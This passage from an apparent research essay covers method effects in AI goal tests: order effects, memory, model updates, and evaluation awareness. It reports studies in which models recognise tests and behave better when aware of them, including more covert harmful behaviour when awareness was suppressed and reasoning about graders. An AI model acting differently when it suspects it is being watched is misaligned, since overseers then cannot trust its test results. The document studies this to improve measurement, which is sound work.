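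A fresh context separates the two tests immediately. If the weights, settings and prompt stay the same, waiting a month before the second test separates them no further. Testing without a delay also avoids the objection to delays in surveys, because the model's goal has no chance to change between tests. In the equation, a fresh context removes o₁o₂ and leaves w at 1.

Some random error between runs will remain however long the wait between tests. Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *CAPE*, gave seven models a 120-item personality test three times under identical conditions, with the randomness setting at zero. GPT-4-Turbo gave the same answer all three times on only 84% of the items, while three other models did so on every item.

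Response habits stored in a model's weights survive both a delay and a fresh context. In their main analysis, Meyer and colleagues put every item in a fresh context and still found that response bias was the main source of differences between models. The models could not see their earlier answers, so they could not have been matching them.

Meyer and colleagues also ran the open-weight models with the preceding items visible, and the strong negative correlation between reverse-keying and apparent consistency remained. In some of these runs, the model saw a human participant's earlier answers in place of its own. Context may still affect bias, since bias could grow or shrink on every instrument without changing this correlation much. Meyer and colleagues tested the proprietary models only in fresh contexts, so the comparison does not cover them.

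### When the tests share a conversation

In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) measured how much one answer affects the next. He wrote yes-or-no questions about 120 subjects and paired questions about the same subject, such as whether chess is a sport and whether it is physically demanding. He ran each of 3,600 ordered pairs twice, inserting "Yes" as the model's first answer in one conversation and "No" in the other, and recorded the probability of a yes to the second question. The two conversations were otherwise identical, so any difference in that probability came from the inserted word.

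Changing the first answer moved this probability by an average of between 0.06 and 0.22 in 21 of 22 open-weight models, and by 0.71 in the other, which was very small. But the instruction-tuned models already gave their second answer a probability of at least 99% in about two-thirds of the pairs, which left little room for change. Answers to a goal test may be less certain and so easier to move.

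In 15 of the 19 instruction-tuned models, a first yes made a second yes less likely for most pairs, so the effect is not simply a tendency to repeat answers. Some of this may be reasonable, since calling chess a sport may count against calling it mainly a hobby. The direction can also depend on the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. In one Qwen model, a first yes made a second yes more likely in 12% of pairs when the prompt described a survey respondent and in 81% when it described a helpful assistant.

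A little algebra shows what this could do to a test battery. Suppose a model answers one question about computers and then one about research funds in the same conversation. If it kept the computers, its chance of keeping the funds is higher by an amount c. Its average score on the second test is then q + cp, where p is its rate of keeping the computers and q is its rate of keeping the funds after returning the computers. If p and q are unrelated and vary equally across the panel, the two tests correlate at

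r = c / √(1 + c²)

Two unrelated tests correlate at about 0.20 when c is 0.2 and at −0.20 when c is −0.2. A negative c would also hide some of the agreement between tests of the same goal. If c is positive for some models and negative for others, the effects largely cancel in the correlation, but each model's second score still depends on its first answer.

Armstrong inserted the first answers himself and used only short yes-or-no questions, so results may differ on longer tests. Sandhan and colleagues tested a full questionnaire, asking each question in a new context or all of them in one continuous session, with the answer options in three different orders. GPT-4-Turbo gave the same answer under all three orders on 45% of the items in new contexts and on 91% in a continuous session.

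Some of this large apparent gain in reliability may come from the model following its own earlier answers. To test this, Sandhan and colleagues replaced all the earlier answers with option C, the neutral midpoint, which the models had originally chosen only two or three times in 120 items. GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo then chose C 30 to 35 times, and Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B switched to it completely. A continuous session also did not always improve agreement. When they varied the wording of the instructions instead of the option order, GPT-4-Turbo's agreement was 32.5% in the session, compared with 52.5% in new contexts. A change in wording may affect a few early answers, which then influence the rest.

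These models date from 2024 or earlier, but order effects also appear in more recent work. *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026) had Gemini play 1,144 characters and answer 36 survey questions as each of them, using one prompt per character. Depending on the question, up to 14% of the characters changed their answer when the questions were repeated in the same order, and up to 32% did when the order was random. The same-order runs show that order doesn't account for all of the changes seen with random order.

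Long sessions can also strengthen social desirability bias. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* cites work by Salecha and colleagues in which models gave more socially desirable answers as questions accumulated, by up to 1.2 standard deviations. Two goal tests given late in the same session could agree because of this bias.

Measuring an order effect requires questions on which the model's answer can change. In a pilot study, Kang asked a small Qwen model pairs of questions in both orders. Its answers were nearly certain for 17 of 18 pairs, and swapping the answer labels changed some of the results. Finding no order effect in such data would be weak evidence that order doesn't matter.

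Sandhan and colleagues object to testing each question in isolation because real users have conversations. Their objection is reasonable for goal tests, since a model might start hoarding computers only after a long discussion of shortages. To keep both tests realistic without a shared history, researchers can give each its own conversation on an unrelated subject and compare the results with those from a fresh context. *Beyond the Final Prompt* (2026) similarly gives a model the same final message after the full conversation, with no history, and after a short summary of the conversation. In a goal test, the difference between the first two answers would show how much the history affects the model's response.

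### Where calendar time matters

Time between tests matters when something changes between them. The most direct case is an agent with persistent memory, which saves notes from one conversation and loads them into later ones, so a new conversation isn't a fresh context. Waiting doesn't clear this memory, because a saved note stays unchanged until someone deletes or rewrites it. During the delay, the agent may also save new notes that affect the second test, so waiting can add a confound and may not remove any shared error.

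Researchers can instead copy the agent's memory before testing and start each test from that copy. Neither test can then influence the other, but both still begin with the same notes. A note such as "the user hates waste" could make the agent keep both computers and funds. Repeating both tests with several different memories would show how much the notes affect the results.

When researchers access a model through a company's servers, the company may update it without notice, so two tests a month apart may measure different models. An update might weaken a shared habit or change the goal, and researchers couldn't tell from the scores alone which had happened. Meyer and colleagues gave the proprietary models their personality questionnaire on April 15, 2026 and their risk instruments on May 27. Comparing a model's results on the two sets assumes that the model stayed the same for those six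 weeks.

The effect of one answer on the next can change considerably between releases. Two models in Armstrong's study share the same base model but had different later training. In the original Qwen3-4B, a first yes made a second yes more likely in 52% of pairs, compared with 12% in the later release. The developer gave these two versions different names, but an unannounced update could have a similar effect.

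With a hosted model, running both tests on the same day and alternating between them in fresh contexts is safer. If a gap is unavoidable, researchers can repeat some questions on both dates to check whether the model has changed. Answers vary even without an update, so this check needs many trials. Plisiecki and colleagues gave 50 models three items twice with identical prompts, and only 70.5% of the paired answers matched. An 80% chance of detecting a shift from 50% to 60% on a repeated question requires about 400 trials on each date.

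Shared error can also arise over time if test items enter the training data of later models. If researchers publish both resource tests and explain that keeping resources is a warning sign, a model trained on this text may return the computers and the funds whatever its goal. The two tests will then agree because of the published text. If only one test enters the training data, their agreement may fall. A model whose training has ended is not affected unless it can look the tests up. For later models, a longer gap between the two tests gives no protection, so researchers need to keep the items private or write new ones after the model's training data cutoff.

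Giving one test at an early training checkpoint and the other at a later one also confounds differences between the tests with changes in the model, which can include changes in the method effects. Between the base and instruction-tuned versions of the three models Armstrong tested, the share of question pairs in which answering yes to the first question encouraged a yes to the second fell from 63% to 44%, from 74% to 52%, and from 93% to 48%.

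A better design is to give the model both goal tests and a marker task at every checkpoint, each in a fresh context. If both goal scores rise during training while the marker score stays flat, a growing bias toward one answer label is less likely to explain the rise. The goal scores could still rise together because the model is getting better at understanding the scenarios, so researchers would also need to measure that ability.

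## Reducing the sense of being evaluated

A fresh context removes the influence of earlier answers, but the prompt can still look like a test. People who think someone is judging them often give the answer that makes them look good, which survey researchers call social desirability bias. The usual remedies are meant to weaken the respondent's motive to do this.

### Remedies for people

Anonymity gives people less reason to choose answers that others would approve of. In their 2024 review, Podsakoff and colleagues cite research by Lelkes and colleagues suggesting that complete anonymity leads people to report more undesirable behavior. But it may also make them less accurate and more willing to settle for any passable answer, because nobody can hold them accountable. More admissions are therefore weak evidence of more honesty, and the review warns against assuming that anonymity reduces method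 bias.

Researchers can also assure respondents that no answer is right or wrong, or that their employer will see only group totals. They can use a cover story to hide the study's purpose. Employees who don't know that researchers are studying the link between supportive managers and helpful staff can't shape their answers to fit it. The cover story targets demand characteristics, which are hidden cues in a question about how to answer it. Assurances and cover stories both depend on respondents believing them.

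Neutral wording changes the question instead. The evidence for the problem it addresses is fairly strong, since several studies have found that people endorse an item more when independent judges rate it as more desirable. Cui and colleagues found this effect to be as strong when people rated their peers as when they rated themselves, so a wish to protect one's own image can't be the whole explanation, and getting the scores from a second source may not remove the bias. Neutral wording also has a limit, because some subjects, such as sabotage at work, sound bad however they are described.

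### Motive without feelings

Researchers can study this bias without deciding whether a language model can feel embarrassed. Because training rewards some answers over others, a model may tend to give the answer a grader would reward whenever a prompt resembles a graded task. For measurement, researchers can define "motive" as the change in a model's answers when cues about evaluation change and everything else stays the same. Under this definition, a promise of anonymity matters only if it changes the answers.

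In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) gave models a 100-item questionnaire on five broad personality traits, in batches of one to 20 questions, with a new context for each batch. When GPT-4 saw 20 questions at once instead of one, its scores moved toward the socially desirable end of all five traits. Other models shifted less. Going from one question to ten per batch shifted scores by 1.06 standard deviations of human scores for GPT-4, 0.98 for Llama 3 and 0.18 for Llama 2.

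Salecha and colleagues attribute the shift to the models recognizing the test. Given only five random questions, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified them as part of a personality survey more than 90% of the time. But a larger batch also lets a model match its earlier answers, so varying batch size alone can't establish the cause. Telling GPT-4 that it was taking a personality survey and then asking one question shifted its answers about as much as asking five questions together, which is better evidence for recognition. Even so, the label also tells the model that the test measures personality traits, so it may work partly by indicating which answers look good.

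A tendency to agree doesn't explain the result. GPT-4's shift was 1.22 standard deviations with the standard items, 1.15 when all the items were positively worded and 0.54 when all were reversed. If agreement caused the drop with reversed items, the shift on the standard questionnaire, which mixes both kinds, should have been between the other two. The negations in the reversed items may have weakened the bias in some other way.

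More recent models can also shift their answers a long way when asked to. Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, had nine models from the GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 families play 50 characters with known personalities. As each character, the models rated 60 statements twice, once with instructions to be honest and once to make a very good impression. Every model shifted toward the desirable end of all five traits. This shows that the models can identify the desirable answers. It does not show how often they give those answers without being asked to, which Salecha and colleagues measured.

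### Awareness as a method factor

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably in a test. It can affect every test in a battery, whatever the answer format. For a single model,

measured score = score when unaware + a × b

where a is the share of trials in which the model recognizes the test and b is the change in its score when it does. Suppose a model keeps the spare computers in 90% of trials when unaware and 40% when aware, so b is −50 points. If it recognizes the test in 80% of trials, its measured score is 90 − 40 = 50%. A second test that is equally easy to recognize could give the same figure, and the two would agree on a score far below the one the model would get if it were unaware.

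Across a panel, the effect of awareness on correlations depends on how much the models' reactions differ. Suppose all models recognize two tests at rates a₁ and a₂, and each model's reaction b is the same on both tests but varies between models independently of their goals. Awareness then adds a₁a₂Var(b) to the covariance between the tests. If every model reacts in the same way, Var(b) is zero and awareness adds nothing.

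Anthropic faced this problem with a suite of tests that put Claude Haiku 4.5 in extreme situations, such as an opportunity to commit blackmail. According to a passage from the model's system card (the developer's report on its testing) quoted in Willison (2025), Anthropic withheld the full results because the model often stated that it was in a test and the suite consisted of many similar variants of three scenarios. Anthropic expected awareness of being tested to be high throughout, even where the model didn't mention it, so agreement among the variants would have been little reassurance.

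### How well models recognize tests

Needham and colleagues (2025) made the first systematic measurement of how well models recognize tests. They showed nine models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked whether each came from a test or real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gives the best results as 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agent tasks. These figures are the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

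Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with 12 models and 746 more recent transcripts. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6, and the newest model from each of the three proprietary developers scored highest in its family. These scores are closer to an upper limit than to a typical level of awareness, because the models were asked directly, whereas nothing in an ordinary test prompts a model to consider the question.

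The measurement itself has method effects. When the researchers used only real conversations, which model wrote the replies explained 11.25% of the variation in how test-like the conversations seemed. Every judge rated conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. The wording of the question mattered even more in some cases. On two sets of tests, GPT-5.4 almost never answered "test" when asked about the motivation for the task, but it usually did when asked where the transcript came from. A realistic task can evidently look like part of a benchmark and still seem to have a practical purpose.

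Researchers can also count how often models mention being in a test. In September 2025, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and OpenAI reported that the rate rose from about 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, the summary of a talk by Apollo's Hobbhahn (2025) also gives 20.6%, but it attributes a starting rate of 1–2% to another model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Li and colleagues cite rates of up to one-third for that model in tests of scheming. Rates from different scenarios are therefore weak evidence of a trend.

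The rate at which models mention being tested has reportedly fallen in some 2026 models and risen in others. According to Forkast, a trade publication, Apollo found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned alignment testing in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 describes the rate as significantly higher than in earlier models.

A lower rate of mentioning testing doesn't show that a model recognizes fewer tests. Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned testing less than its predecessor did, but Anthropic concluded that it could often tell tests from real use without saying so, according to a system card passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic examined internal activity and found signs that the model suspected testing in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioral tests, according to an unofficial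 summary by hugobowne in *Evaluation Awareness*.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) compared internal and stated awareness of being tested in six open-weight models. In every model, a simple measure of internal activity distinguished test prompts from ordinary conversations with a score above 0.7 at the best layer. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to an honesty benchmark contained no sign of awareness. The correlation between the two measures was below 0.19, and in four models it was no higher than with a random measure of internal activity.

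This relation is weak partly because the models rarely mentioned being tested. If only about 5% of answers mention a test, even an internal measure that ranked all of those answers above the rest would correlate with the mentions at only about 0.4. The internal measure may also respond to subject matter, since the test prompts and the ordinary conversations covered different topics. Neither measure is good enough to use alone as a correction.

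### Does recognition change behavior?

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) defines evaluation awareness as both distinguishing tests from real use and adapting to the difference. It is better to measure the two separately. In the equation, *a* is recognition and *b* is the change in behavior. A model that recognizes every test but doesn't change its behavior still has an accurate score.

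The strongest evidence on b comes from experiments that alter a model's internal activity. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes a system card, apparently that of Claude Opus 4.6, describing an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed a pattern associated with testing. The model mentioned testing less and misbehaved moderately more. Suppressing random patterns had a much smaller effect, so general disruption is an unlikely explanation. But suppressing other patterns associated with awareness also had a much smaller effect, so the result depends on which pattern researchers choose. Hobbhahn describes a similar result, in which removing awareness increased covert harmful behavior and adding it reduced such behavior.

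The size of the effect varies between models. For Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic reported a tendency to reason about how its work would be graded, with "only modest behavioral effects". Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, conclude that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of some alignment tests. They study the broader habit of reasoning about grading or oversight, whether or not the model thinks it is being tested. In o3 and newer OpenAI models, this habit grew during capabilities training, and the increase appeared in alignment tests, capability tests and games.

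A habit that appears in so many settings could affect a whole battery of tests. But reasoning about a grader doesn't always change the final answer, so counting such reasoning measures something closer to a than to b.

### Why a neutral marker can miss it

A model can sometimes tell from a test's content that it is being tested. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* describes about 100 variants of one environment, and the model reasoned extensively about grading or oversight only in the one where it had to write a realistic phishing email. Claude Mythos Preview's clear statements that it was aware of being tested also came mainly from the most extreme scenarios and those designed to suggest testing. Asking a model to sort rivers and minerals is unlikely to raise the same suspicion.

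A marker task with such neutral content will therefore miss this part of the shared error. Suppose two tests measure unrelated goals, and each has a loading of 0.4 on answer format and 0.5 on awareness. They correlate at 0.16 + 0.25 = 0.41. Two neutral markers with the same format loading correlate with the tests, and with each other, at 0.16. The two-marker formula estimates the method part as 0.16 × 0.16 / 0.16 = 0.16, which leaves

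partial r = (0.41 − 0.16) / (1 − 0.16) = 0.30

when the right answer is zero. Comparing the two pairings of markers and tests would not reveal the error, since both give 0.16.

Making the marker more sensitive creates other problems. A question about reporting a colleague's misconduct might make the model suspect a test, but the answer could also reflect the goal under study. Researchers could instead ask which of two equally urgent hospital deliveries should leave first. The model might still suspect a test, but neither choice looks better, so the suspicion would not push it toward either one. A marker can detect this bias only if one answer looks better, and it is hard to write such a question without also measuring something substantive.

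### Crossing content with setting

Researchers can look for the missing error by varying the task and its setting separately. The model either files reports or manages spare computers in a simulated office, and each task has a version that is obviously a test and a realistic one. In the obvious version, the prompt calls the task an exercise and includes only the facts that bear on the decision. The realistic version has ordinary names, unrelated emails and untidy files.

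| Content and score | Obvious test | Realistic setting | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral: reports left in the default folder | 55% | 60% | −5 points |
| Goal-relevant: spare computers kept | 40% | 70% | −30 points |

The interaction is the difference between the two differences:

(40 − 70) − (55 − 60) = −25 points

An obvious setting lowers both scores by 5 points, perhaps because a short prompt makes the model more inclined to act. It lowers the goal score by another 25 points. Correcting for the neutral task would raise the goal score in the obvious setting from 40% to 45%, still far below the 70% in the realistic setting. With 200 trials in each of the four cells, chance is very unlikely to produce a 25-point interaction.

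The interaction does not prove awareness, because the extra emails might mention a busy month ahead, which would make keeping the computers more sensible. Researchers can check this by asking people who don't know the study's purpose which choice is better for the company in each version.

They also need to measure recognition, since the realistic version may still look like a test. Suppose the model, when asked in a separate context, identifies 90% of the obvious goal transcripts as tests and 40% of the realistic ones. Recognition then falls by 50 points, while the score rises by 25 after subtracting the 5-point effect of the setting. If the relation is linear, removing the remaining 40% would add another 20 points, and the model would keep the computers in 90% of trials when unaware of the test. This estimate depends on measuring recognition accurately, and asking directly may overstate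 how often the model noticed during the task.

With a panel of models, researchers can calculate each model's interaction on two goal tests. If models with a large interaction on one test also have a large one on the other, awareness of being evaluated probably contributes to the agreement between the tests.

### Assurances, wording and realism

Although assurances are the easiest remedy to apply to a language model, they are the hardest to trust because telling the model that there are no right answers may itself suggest a questionnaire. Salecha and colleagues found that merely naming the survey shifted GPT-4's answers. Okada and colleagues didn't include a condition without instructions, so their study doesn't show whether asking for honesty reduces the bias. Researchers who want to use an assurance or a cover story should run the same test with and without it, then compare the scores and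 how often the model recognizes that it is being tested.

Neutral wording has better evidence behind it. Okada and colleagues had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rate how desirable each statement was, then paired statements about different traits with nearly equal ratings. The models being tested indicated which statement in each pair described them better. The instruction to impress produced a significant shift in all 45 combinations of model and trait when the models rated statements singly, but in only four when the statements were in matched pairs.

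The matched pairs recovered the characters' assigned personalities somewhat less well, possibly in part because there were 30 comparisons instead of 60 ratings, though most correlations stayed at 0.50 or higher. For the spare computers, a matched item might offer a choice between keeping them for next month's work and returning them to save money, if raters consider both equally sensible. Even if the model still recognizes the test, that recognition then has less effect on its answer. But the milder the reason for keeping the computers, the less keeping them may show about a tendency to hoard resources.

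Making tests more realistic reduces recognition itself, so it could help with every test in the battery, but it is difficult. Li and colleagues used a technique for building test material from actual use, in which other models rewrite up to the last nine messages of real conversations. Which model had originally written the replies still explained 8.4% to 11.3% of the variation in how test-like the conversations seemed. Some subjects, such as blackmail, will look suspicious in any setting. Li and colleagues recommend reporting how recognizable a test is alongside its results, and researchers using a battery of goal tests would need that figure for each test.
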